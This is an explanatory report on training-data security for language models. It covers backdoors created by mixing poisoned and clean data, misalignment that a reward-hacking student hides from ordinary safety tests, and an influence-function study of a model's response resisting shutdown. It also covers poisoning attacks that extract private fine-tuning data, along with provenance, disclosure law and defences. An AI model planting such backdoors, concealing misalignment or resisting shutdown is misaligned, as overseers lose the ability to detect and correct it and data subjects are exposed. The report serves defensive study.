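The students never answered in German when the question contained a different name or no name. With the dataset fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were. Removing the names from the data eliminated the effect in all nine settings the team tried.

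The same pattern appeared without a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests from a user named Michael, each answered with an obsolete bird name from an 1838 book. The model then answered Michael's other questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 requests from other users to the training data, answered with bird names still in use, raised this rate to 71.9%.

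A more worrying experiment trained student models on examples of cheating that came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that permits the cheating during training. Some students also saw clean examples, which were honest answers to similar tasks under a normal instruction. Under the inoculation prompt, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, and a student trained only on cheating examples did so 6.7% of the time. The rate rose to 15.7% when the data was 20% cheating examples and 80% clean ones. With that same mix, the rate under the normal instruction was 4.5%, so an ordinary safety test would have shown little wrong. The student figures come from the point in each run when misalignment under the inoculation prompt was highest, so the rates might be lower at the end of training.

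### A two-feature explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression. Every poisoned example has two features, the number-list task and the name Michael. Let w<sub>1</sub> be how strongly the model links German to the task and w<sub>2</sub> how strongly it links German to the name. The poisoned examples require only that w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> be close to 1, so they don't determine how much each feature contributes. Training favours small changes to the model, and linking German to the task takes a smaller change because the task is a much larger feature than one name. An ordinary question contains no number list, so the student answers in English.

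The clean examples have the task without the German, which pushes w<sub>1</sub> towards 0. The name is then the only remaining explanation. With n<sub>p</sub> poisoned and n<sub>c</sub> clean examples of exactly the same task, the model minimises

n<sub>p</sub>(w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub> − 1)² + n<sub>c</sub>w<sub>1</sub>² + 50w<sub>1</sub>² + 1,500w<sub>2</sub>².

The last two terms penalize changes to the model. With only the 5,000 poisoned examples, the solution is w<sub>1</sub> ≈ 0.96 and w<sub>2</sub> ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples changes it to w<sub>1</sub> ≈ 0.01 and w<sub>2</sub> ≈ 0.76, so the name alone produces most of the trait.

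The researchers chose the penalties of 50 and 1,500 for illustration, so the close match with the measured 0% and 72% isn't evidence for the theory. Better support comes from its prediction that clean data strengthens the poison's effect less when the two are less alike. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions reduced the German rate to 0%. In the cheating experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, compared with 15.7% with closely matched tasks. But the theory can't explain why 50,000 or more poisoned lists were enough to affect Gemma 3 4B without any clean ones.

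Besides a digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues tested only two small language models, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they trained these on data constructed for the purpose. Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the backdoor appeared but usually faded later in training. Nobody has shown the effect in pre-training or in a frontier model.

### Checking the mixture

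Even so, the results undermine the common practice of checking data one part at a time, because approving each part doesn't establish that the whole is safe. A reviewer who read Michael's lists one by one would see only numbers. A developer who trained a trial model on each dataset separately would get no German answers from either model, but would create a backdoor by training on both datasets together.

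The most direct remedy is to test a model trained on the actual mixture. A developer needs to test only the combination of datasets it plans to use, and to repeat the test whenever that combination changes. Testing every combination would be impractical, since even 20 datasets can form more than a million. The tests also have to include whatever triggers the misbehavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common remedies, including mixing in harmless data, can make a model pass standard tests while it still misbehaves in contexts that resemble its training. Such triggers are hard to list in advance, according to the paper, but a reasonable start would be to repeat the safety questions with the names, templates and background instructions that occur in only one part of the training data.

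Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising those features before mixing, so that the model has nothing to link the trait to. They haven't tested this as a defence, though their results without names are encouraging. The defence would be harder to apply to real data, where the distinguishing feature could be a subject or a writing style.

Using teacher and student models with different origins should prevent most subliminal learning. However, Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment in which a preference passed between different base models, though the text still contained hints of it. This precaution also would not have prevented the backdoor from the bird names, because the names came from a book. Two models with different names may also share a base model, as the Instruct and Think versions of Olmo 3 do.

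Methods for finding hidden traits are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) introduces STIFLE, which finds and blocks a subliminal trait without prior knowledge of what the trait is. The paper tests STIFLE on one 7-billion-parameter model and leaves trigger-dependent traits to future work. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found traces of a trait in the gradients of number lists, but they had created the trait by directly altering the teacher model's internal activity.

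Developers can also record which model wrote each example, which base model it was built on and what instructions it had. Gisler and colleagues suggest using these records and testing the teacher model itself for unwanted traits, which may be easier to detect there than in its output. In the German experiment, the problem was not visible in the lists, but a record of the teacher's instructions would have revealed it immediately.

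## Tracing and auditing training data

An auditor could have learned what went into the German dataset from a record of the teacher's instructions. Auditors may also want to know whether a model trained on a particular text, or which texts caused a particular behavior. These questions need different evidence. A developer that has a complete list of its training documents may still not know which of them led the model to flatter people. Similarly, a novelist can show that a chatbot recites her book without finding out which dataset it came from.

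### Records that reveal tampering

A provenance record lists where each dataset came from, when the developer obtained it and what anyone has done to it since. Developers can make such a record hard to falsify in four steps:

1. Software computes a hash of the dataset. Changing one character produces a completely different hash.
2. The person responsible signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who signed and that the data is still the same.
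3. Whoever later filters or edits the data signs the new version, and the old version stays on file.
4. A ledger stores the entries in order, each containing the hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry no longer fits the entries after it.

In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and other security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK recommend signed datasets and an append-only ledger. They call for the same protection for fine-tuning and preference data as for pre-training data. Version control links each trained model to the exact data used to train it, so a team that discovers a poisoned source can look up which models were trained on it.

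A signature, like a hash of a web crawl, doesn't show that the data was free of poison when someone signed it. The agencies therefore also advise checking data before accepting it, and asking suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from known compromised data. The word "known" weakens the certification a lot, since a supplier who never checked the data could honestly sign it.

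The NSA guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors, and parts of it are poorly suited to developers who train on web-scale data. Its advice to use only authoritative sources where possible would rule out most of Common Crawl. The append-only ledger it recommends also conflicts with deleting personal data on request, though a developer could keep the hash and delete the text.

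Batzolis and colleagues warn that an attacker could alter the records to disguise poisoned data, and that very detailed records may leak information about a company's infrastructure.

Documentation written for people can record what hashes can't, such as why someone collected the data and what it leaves out. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a standard "datasheet" for this in 2018, but datasets are still documented inconsistently. In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them. The equivalent document for a model is a model card, and a study cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had one.

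Auditors also need agreed names for what might have gone wrong. In 2025 the US standards institute NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The taxonomy is more useful for describing an incident than for finding its source. Batzolis and colleagues point out that it treats everything before deployment as a single training phase. It therefore doesn't separate a planted web page from a flipped preference label, even though different parties would hold the relevant records.

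### What the law makes developers publish

Since 2 August 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open. The summary must follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers all training from pre-training to alignment. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

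California's Civil Code section 3111 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 and requires developers to post a new disclosure for each substantial modification. Its narrow exemptions include systems used only to fly aircraft and those used only by federal agencies for defence.

| Subject | EU template | California |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three broad bands for each type | Number of data points, in ranges if preferred |
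| Public datasets | Names of the large ones | Sources or owners |
| Crawled websites | The top 10% of domains by amount of content | No list required |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | Whether the developer bought or licensed data |
| Personal data | Whether the developer trained on its users' data | Whether the datasets include personal information |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it | Whether the developer used any |
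| Cleaning | General measures against illegal content | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why |

Neither law requires developers to disclose the exact mix of sources, a list of documents or a filter's error rates. The EU's middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's pre-training mix would fall in the same band as a collection several thousand times smaller. The Commission says it left out such details to protect trade secrets. It encourages developers to tell copyright holders on request whether they crawled a particular site, but this is voluntary.

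The EU form is also poorly suited to finding unsafe data. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. All the post-training data for the smaller Olmo 3 came to less than 1% of the volume of its pre-training text, so a public fine-tuning dataset of that size could go unnamed even if training on it undid the model's refusals. The form was written chiefly for copyright and data protection purposes, for which a size threshold makes more sense.

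Compliance was slow at first. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries and a similar document from Microsoft, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded each on 242 questions about how transparent it was and how far people could act on it. The summary for Apertus got the highest grades, an A and an A+.

The large companies have since published summaries, but these received much lower grades. In the December 2026 list from AIAL, where the project is based, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has a C and a D+. The small French developer Pleias has an A+ for both. Openness therefore seems to depend more on whether a developer is willing than on how much work the form takes.

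*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most developers named Common Crawl without giving the version, so nobody could look up which pages were in it, and that no developer had listed the specific sites it crawled. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation, and endings such as .com and .org in the space for domain names.

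The first California disclosures were no more specific. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only general descriptions. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure lists broad groups, such as public material and data from partners, and gives a starting date of around 2018. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

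xAI is trying to overturn the Californian law. It argues that the law compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague and would force it to give up trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, partly because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. The appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, so the law remained in force. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, supports California, arguing in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that accurate facts about a commercial product deserve a more relaxed constitutional test.

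xAI's objection and the critics' complaint pull in opposite directions. The more general a summary can be, the harder it is to argue that it reveals a trade secret, but the less anyone can learn from it.

### Testing whether a model trained on a text

When a developer won't publish its data, an outsider has to look for traces in the model. The cleanest method is to plant a canary, a unique random string, before the data is collected. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a standard measure for this in 2019. Suppose that the canary is a random nine-digit number, one of N = 1 billion possibilities. The auditor ranks all of them by how probable the model finds them, and calculates

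exposure = log<sub>2</sub> N − log<sub>2</sub> (rank of the canary).

If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is about 30. If the model never saw it, every rank is equally likely, and an exposure of 10 or more would occur about once in 1,000 tests. The auditor therefore knows how often the test would wrongly indicate that a developer trained on the number.

Membership inference tests use a model's behaviour to infer whether a text was in its training data. Jie Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that most of these tests can't prove that a particular model was trained on a given text, because the auditor has no fair comparison sample of texts that the developer could have used but didn't. Auditors often substitute articles published after the training cutoff. But those articles mention newer people and events, so a model may predict them less accurately even if it never trained on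 the older articles.

If the comparison is fair, combining weak signals from many texts can give strong evidence. Suppose a membership test has an AUC of only 0.55, which makes it nearly useless for one text. If an author has 1,000 published texts and 1,000 unpublished drafts of the same kind, and their scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the average scores of the two groups would differ by about four standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed such a test, called dataset inference, in 2024. However, few authors have a thousand comparable drafts, and published versions have usually had more editing.

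Canaries can fail for a different reason, because a model may not memorise them. In 2024, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted "copyright traps" in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. They couldn't detect medium-length sentences repeated 100 times. They could detect longer sentences repeated 1,000 times, with an AUC of 0.75. However, deduplication can remove exact repeats. A failed test therefore doesn't show that the developer left the text out. These tests also require the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

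Developers have an easier task because they can plant canaries after filtering and deduplication. Canaries planted at that stage are a good check on how much a model memorises, but they are little help in checking whether filtering and deduplication worked.

### Estimating which examples caused a behaviour

Knowing that a text was in the training data doesn't establish that it mattered. Influence functions, a statistical method that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The influence of an example z is

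−∇f(θ)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ).

- θ is the list of the trained model's parameters.
- f(θ) is the behaviour under study, for example the log probability of a harmful answer, and ∇f(θ) is how much it responds to each parameter. The T turns this column of numbers into a row, so that the multiplication gives a single number.
- L(z, θ) is the model's loss on example z, and its gradient ∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which that loss rises fastest.
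- H, the Hessian, describes how the average training loss curves as the parameters change. Its inverse, H<sup>−1</sup>, converts the push from one example into the change that remains after the other examples have pushed back.

The minus sign is there because training moves against the gradient. If the result is positive, giving z more weight would strengthen the behaviour. Removing z from a dataset of n examples changes f by about −1/n times the influence of z.

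A model with one parameter, θ, shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the data is 1, 2, 3 and 10, the loss for each number z is ½(θ − z)², and the behaviour is θ itself. Training sets θ to the average, 4. The Hessian H is 1, so the influence of the 10 is 10 − 4 = 6, and the formula predicts that removing it changes the average by −6/4 = −1.5. The true change is −2, since the average of the rest is 2. The gap would almost vanish with thousands of examples.

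This calculation is much harder for language models. A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, too many to store, let alone invert. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their approximation, EK-FAC, ignores most interactions between layers and replaces each layer's block of the Hessian with a product of much smaller matrices. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs then requires storing about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. They also used a text search to pick candidate examples, because calculating a gradient for every training document takes about as much computation as training the model again.

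For a small model's response that it didn't want to be shut down, the most influential training texts mostly shared its wording. For the largest model, they covered related ideas, such as survival and AI systems with human emotions. But influence fell to nearly zero when a training text gave the key phrases in the opposite order from the prompt, so the method may reflect how these models learn more closely than a topic search would.

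Other evidence on influence functions is less favourable. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it, which isn't true of large models. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that the estimates were fragile for deep networks, with accuracy depending on the network's size and training settings. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that the estimates often don't match the effect of retraining without an example. They better match the effect of adjusting the finished model while keeping it close to its current predictions. In 2024 Zhe Li and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly on most tasks when applied to fine-tuned language models.

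Influence scores are a reasonable way to choose which documents to read first, but they are weak evidence for blaming a particular document, or its author, for what a model does.

### Matching text and retraining

Direct text matching is simpler, but it works only if the training data is available. Ai2's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, takes an answer from one of the institute's open models and shows where passages of it appear word for word in the training data. It searches about 4.6 trillion tokens, usually within seconds, using an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. This order lets the tool find a phrase by repeatedly halving the range left to search, which takes about 42 steps, since 2<sup>42</sup> is roughly 4.4 trillion. The tool keeps the longest and most unusual matches and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole answer.

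A match proves that the text was in the training data, which an influence score can't do. But the OLMoTrace paper cautions that a match doesn't prove the document caused the answer. The model might have written the same sentence after reading a hundred paraphrases. Matching would also find nothing useful in the number lists that passed a preference for owls from one model to another.

The two approaches can give different answers to the same query. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues traced facts in an 8-billion-parameter model through more than 160 billion tokens of pre-training text. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while their gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affected the model's prediction. An auditor would therefore use keyword search to check for leaked personal details and the gradient-based method to investigate a harmful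 tendency.

The most direct way to test whether data caused a behaviour is to retrain without that data and see whether the behaviour disappears. Testing each of Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pre-training documents this way, at 56 days a run, would take nearly 600 million years on Ai2's cluster. One document's effect would also usually be smaller than the random differences between runs. Researchers therefore remove groups of examples, or train many small models on random subsets and check whether the attribution scores predict how those models differ. Retraining only the fine-tuning stage takes much less compute, so most attempts to trace unsafe behaviour have focused on that stage.

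### Tracing unsafe behaviour and removing it

In 2025, Yijun Pan and colleagues looked for unsafe fine-tuning examples by comparing them with a few known harmful ones. They found that harmful answers consist largely of the same harmless words as other answers, which obscured the comparison, and that giving those words less weight improved detection. In 2026, *Follow the Gradient* traced emergent misalignment to insecure code, but not accurately enough to blame individual examples.

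In 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied real preference data from Ai2's OLMo 2. The model trained on it would comply with some dangerous requests if the user added harmless formatting instructions. They ranked preference pairs by whether the difference between the two answers shifted the model's internal activity in the same direction as the unwanted behaviour. To check the ranking, they retrained the model without the highest-ranked pairs, which cut the behaviour by 63%. Swapping those pairs' labels instead cut it by 78%. Their method did better than gradient-based attribution at under a tenth of the cost.

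This is better evidence than a ranking alone, because the behaviour changed when the data did. A clustering version of the method also revealed the behaviour, so the team didn't need to know about it beforehand. But more than a fifth of the behaviour remained after retraining, and nobody has shown that the method can find a few hundred planted documents in a pre-training corpus.

Ranking examples one at a time also works badly when a combination of examples causes the behavior. In Clarke and colleagues' German experiment, the backdoor needed both the poisoned lists and the clean ones, so removing either group would have weakened it. An attribution method could correctly give the clean lists a high score, but a developer who deleted them would leave all the poisoned lists in the dataset.

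### Who can run each audit

| Audit | Developer | Regulator | Outsider, open data | Outsider, closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking signed records | Yes | If the developer supplies them | If the developer publishes them | No |
| Searching the training text | Yes | Only with access to the data | Yes | No |
| Canaries | Yes | With the help of whoever planted them | Yes | Only their own, and often without probabilities |
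| Membership tests | Yes | With access to probabilities | Rarely needed | Sometimes, given a fair comparison |
| Influence functions | Yes | Needs data, parameters and computing power | Yes, at a cost | No |
| Retraining without suspect data | Yes, mostly after pre-training | Unlikely | Small models or fine-tuning | No |

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to models and restrict them from the market, according to *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026). The AI Act also requires most developers to keep a confidential technical file on where their data came from and how they filtered it, which the office can request. But when the office supervises the public summaries, it checks whether developers have filled in the form properly, and the Commission rules out checking whether particular works were in the training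 data.

For a closed model, only the developer can trace a behaviour to its source, and it may have commercial reasons not to publish what it finds. An outside auditor with confidential access to the data could run a search like OLMoTrace's without revealing the corpus, since the technique needs an index of the text, not a public copy. Neither the EU template nor the Californian law requires developers to allow such an audit.

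## How the protections help and hinder one another

Many measures against one risk have side effects on another. An auditor, for example, works best with a complete copy of the training data, but that copy is among the most sensitive things a developer could leak. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) review such side effects in *SoK* and suggest that overfitting and memorisation cause most of them. For instance, Microsoft's trigger scanner looks for poisoned examples that a model has memorised, so a privacy measure that reduces memorisation could leave fewer for it to find. The review mostly covers classifiers, so its explanation is more useful for choosing what to test in language models than for predicting the results.

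### Poison that exposes other people's data

Attackers usually poison data to change what a model does, but they can also do it to make the model reveal other people's data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) hid a random six-digit number in a language model's training text. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find it, but only 230 after the team added 64 poisoned sentences. Records that had been hardest to detect lost the most protection. Someone whose data passes an ordinary privacy test may therefore still be at risk from an attacker who can add to the dataset.

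Hospitals or companies can use cryptography to train a model together without showing one another their records. The cryptography hides the records during training, but a dishonest partner can follow every rule and still contribute data that makes the finished model leak them.

An attacker may be able to learn about private data without access to the dataset, by publishing a tampered base model and waiting for others to fine-tune it on that data. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters. With false alarms limited to 1%, a membership test identified 4.9% of the personal records in the fine-tuning data when the base model was clean and 87.4% when it had been tampered with. Each record appeared ten times, which made detection easier, and the attacker had to know the candidate records already. Feng and Tramèr (2024),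 in a paper also titled *Privacy Backdoors*, reconstructed dozens of fine-tuning examples from text and image classifiers, though the attacker generally needed the fine-tuned model's parameters.

A year later, *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could recover fine-tuning data using only a model's replies. The researchers tampered with open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples, as an unsuspecting developer might. They recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. The tampering did not lower the models' scores on general tests. The attack relies on the developer training the model to predict the questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several fine-tuning tools.

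Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied a much weaker attacker, a member of the public who contributes examples to a shared dataset. When they added 50 poisoned examples to 5,040 clean ones, they could extract 8.8% of other people's questions almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, up from 2.4% without poisoning. Training only on the answers reduced the leakage, but poisoning still increased it in most cases. The questions came from public mathematics and coding datasets, so the experiment doesn't show how easily personal details would leak. But real conversations from the public, like those in WildChat, reach fine-tuning data in a similar way.

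Screening did little to stop this attack. The best filter Furukawa and Oprea tried found 39% of the poisoned examples, and nearly two thirds of the examples it flagged were harmless. A language model acting as a judge found only 4%. Individually, the poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers.

### The limit that differential privacy puts on poison

Differential privacy limits the influence of any one record, so it also limits what a small amount of poison can do. Suppose that an attacker changes k records in a clean dataset D<sub>0</sub>, one at a time, producing D<sub>1</sub>, D<sub>2</sub> and so on up to D<sub>k</sub>. Each dataset differs from the previous one by a single record. If δ is zero, the definition of differential privacy gives

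Pr[M(D<sub>k</sub>) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D<sub>k−1</sub>) ∈ S].

The same limit applies to every earlier change. Combining all k of them gives

Pr[M(D<sub>k</sub>) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>kε</sup> × Pr[M(D<sub>0</sub>) ∈ S].

Differential privacy limits how much a single training record can change the probability of any training outcome. This implies a weaker limit for several records together, called group privacy, which *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) applies to poisoning. With ε = 1, five poisoned records can raise the probability that a model has the planted behaviour by a factor of at most e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. If clean training would produce the behaviour once in a million runs, five poisoned records could raise that to at most about 148 in a million.

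The limit soon becomes useless as the number of records grows. In the same example, it exceeds 100% at 14 records, and for 250 records the factor is about 10<sup>108</sup>. The limit also depends on what counts as a record. VaultGemma's guarantee covers sequences of 1,024 tokens, so the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, which averaged 1,680 tokens each, would fill at least 410 records.

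If δ is not zero, the right-hand side gains an extra term, which *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives as

δ × (e<sup>kε</sup> − 1) ÷ (e<sup>ε</sup> − 1).

For five records and ε = 1, this is about 86δ. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) derives a related limit from the attacker's side. If a loss measures how far the trained model is from what the attacker wants, changing k records can't reduce the expected loss below e<sup>−kε</sup> times its original value. With ε = 1, an attacker who wants to cut this loss to a thousandth has to change at least seven records, so the limit gives little protection.

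Differential privacy's guarantee is much better at protecting a victim's privacy from poison. To measure what a model reveals about one person, we compare training with and without that person's record. Both datasets contain the same poison and differ by only that record, so the factor stays at e<sup>ε</sup> however much poison there is. Tramèr and colleagues point out that differential privacy protects a person's data in any dataset, including a poisoned one.

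The protection from differential privacy is only as strong as the chosen ε. Developers often accept a loose guarantee, with ε above 9, because they assume real attacks fall far short of the theoretical limit. Attacks using Feng and Tramèr's tampered models came close to that limit. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and Zaree, 2026) reports success rates of up to 100% in extracting targeted records, and describes an attack that gets past differential privacy. An attack can't break a correctly proven guarantee, so the defence probably had a loose ε or treated parts of one secret as separate records.

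### What noise and clipping do in practice

Training with differential privacy can suppress the effect of far more poisoned examples than the proof covers. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 67,349 examples to classify the sentiment of sentences. Some examples contained a meaningless trigger and a wrong label. The table gives the share of test sentences with the trigger that the model assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

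| Poisoned records | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

For 67 records and ε = 1, the group limit is a factor of about 10<sup>29</sup>, so the proof offered no protection, yet the attack almost always failed. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a likely reason. Poisoned examples tend to produce unusually large gradients in unusual directions. Clipping shortens these gradients, and the added noise makes their direction matter less. But when thousands of poisoned examples produce gradients in the same direction, the model learns from them as it would from any other common pattern.

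Private training lowered accuracy on clean sentences by at most 2 points with ε = 8 and by up to 7.6 points with ε = 1. The ε = 8 setting protected almost as well against 67 poisoned records, so a developer concerned only about poisoning might prefer it. It would be a poor choice for privacy, because the factor in its privacy guarantee, e<sup>8</sup>, is nearly 3,000.

Earlier studies disagree about how useful this defence is. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes early work in which differential privacy gave some protection against other kinds of poisoning but disappointing results against backdoors, and later work that concluded it is not a defence on its own. Waheed and colleagues cite one study in which private models were more vulnerable than ordinary ones, and another that attributed the benefit to clipping alone. Those studies used small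 networks or simpler models. The Llama result is more relevant here, but it comes from a classifier, and a model that writes text could respond differently.

Waheed and colleagues also tested a filter called ONION, which uses a language model to find and delete words that look out of place. It held the attack's success rate at about 7% to 8% with either 6 or 3,367 poisoned records, because the number of poisoned records doesn't matter once the trigger is gone. The filter would probably miss a trigger that reads naturally, such as a company's name.

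### Side effects of removing copies

Deduplication reduces memorisation and also removes repeated poison. If an attacker plants 250 identical pages, the software keeps only one, which is too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. All 250 survive if the attacker varies them enough, and they then make up a larger share of the data because other documents have been removed. Deduplication removed about three quarters of Olmo 3's web documents, so any varied poison in that data would have become about four times as concentrated. The higher concentration may have little effect, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share.

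Near copies also make it harder to audit a single record. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) reports that adding mislabelled copies of a record increased a membership attack's advantage by 0.24. Adding accurate near copies as well reduced the advantage to 0.34 below its level without any poison. A model can learn most of a record's content from a near copy, so training on the record itself makes less difference. A low score in such a test therefore doesn't mean the content is private, and anyone who can add near copies can distort the result.

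Removing copies before private training can also void the privacy guarantee, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. The guarantee limits how much the probability of any training outcome can change between datasets that differ by one record. But if the software drops every document that has a near copy, one person's document can cause it to drop ten others, so the datasets used for training differ by ten records. With ε = 1, the limit then rises from a factor of 2.7 to e<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000.

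Filters that remove outliers have the same problem, because whether a document is unusual depends on the other documents. A fixed search for email addresses doesn't, because it checks each document separately. Removing duplicates only within each person's own data is also safe if the guarantee treats all of that person's data as one record.

Filters on a model's replies can leak data too. Some services block replies that match their training text, and the blocking reveals what that text contains. Debenedetti and colleagues used this to work out the cutoff date of GitHub Copilot's training data. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from a public language model's training set, and found that keys can leak even if the model hasn't memorised them.

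### Records and erasure

An auditor tracing a fault to its source needs to know where each document came from and often needs the document itself. Both can be sensitive. A note that a conversation came from a certain clinic on a certain day could identify a patient even after software has scrubbed the text. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that leaks from a model's parameters, logs and stored documents require different defences. Differential privacy limits what the model reveals but does not protect an archive of raw text from an intruder.

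Erasure has the opposite drawback, because it can destroy evidence. Suppose a developer deletes a contributor's conversations on request, then discovers six months later that the model has a backdoor. If the poison was in those conversations, nobody can read it or look for similar text from other accounts. A malicious contributor might request deletion for this reason. The developer could still retrain on the remaining data. If the backdoor disappeared, that would suggest deleted data was responsible, but it would not show whose data it was.

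Keeping a hash of the deleted text preserves only part of the evidence. A hash can confirm that a document found elsewhere is the same one, but an auditor can't use it to search the text or calculate the document's influence. A hash of a short personal detail also gives little privacy. There are only 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for a match. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

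A reasonable compromise is to store the raw text separately for a fixed period, with access limited to a few people, then delete it and keep only keyed hashes, general information about sources and the results of earlier tests. If someone asks for erasure sooner, the developer could run its standard poison checks on the data before deleting it, if the law allows enough time. These checks would still miss an attack that nobody knew to look for.

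### What later training repairs

Clean training is most likely to repair a fault when it teaches the opposite behaviour, as safety training did for the backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Clean training can leave other backdoors in place or even strengthen them, as it did in the experiments on agents and on Michael's number lists.

One stage of training can also worsen privacy leaks from another. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their tampered models on the private examples for longer, extraction could become more successful because the models learned the questions better. Furukawa and Oprea cite work by Panda and colleagues in which poisoned pre-training data increased the leakage of personal details from later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can also expose details from earlier training. Borkar and colleagues took four email addresses that had emerged this way and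 repeated the later training with fresh data. The addresses became extractable in only about 36% of trials, so a different batch of harmless text can change whose details leak.

Developers often compress a model after the last round of training so that it costs less to run. Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can appear harmless before compression and behave differently afterwards, so the final safety tests should use the compressed version.

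### Choosing an order

The order of the cleaning steps affects how well each one works. Suppose a 30-word form letter appears many times, each with a different three-word name in the middle. If the software compares runs of five words, two copies share 19 of 33 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.58. With the MinHash settings used earlier (r = 5 and b = 20), it would match a given pair about 73% of the time. If scrubbing has already replaced each name with the same placeholder, the letters are identical and always match.

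Scrubbing every document with a model that recognises names would be expensive, however, and much of the work would go on copies that deduplication later removes. For web text, a sensible order would be:

1. Log each document's source, date and keyed hash before changing anything.
2. Apply cheap rules, such as site blocklists, and replace details that have a fixed format, such as email addresses.
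3. Remove copies, but record how many there were and where they came from.
4. Run slower checks for names, harmful text and suspected poison on the remaining documents.
5. Add canaries, combine the datasets and test a model trained on the final mixture.

The record of copies in step 3 helps with detecting attacks and with erasure. A sudden burst of identical pages on unrelated sites may be a sign of an attack, which deduplication would hide without the record. If the software kept a copy of someone's page from another site, a search for the original address would not find it, but the record can link that address to the copy.

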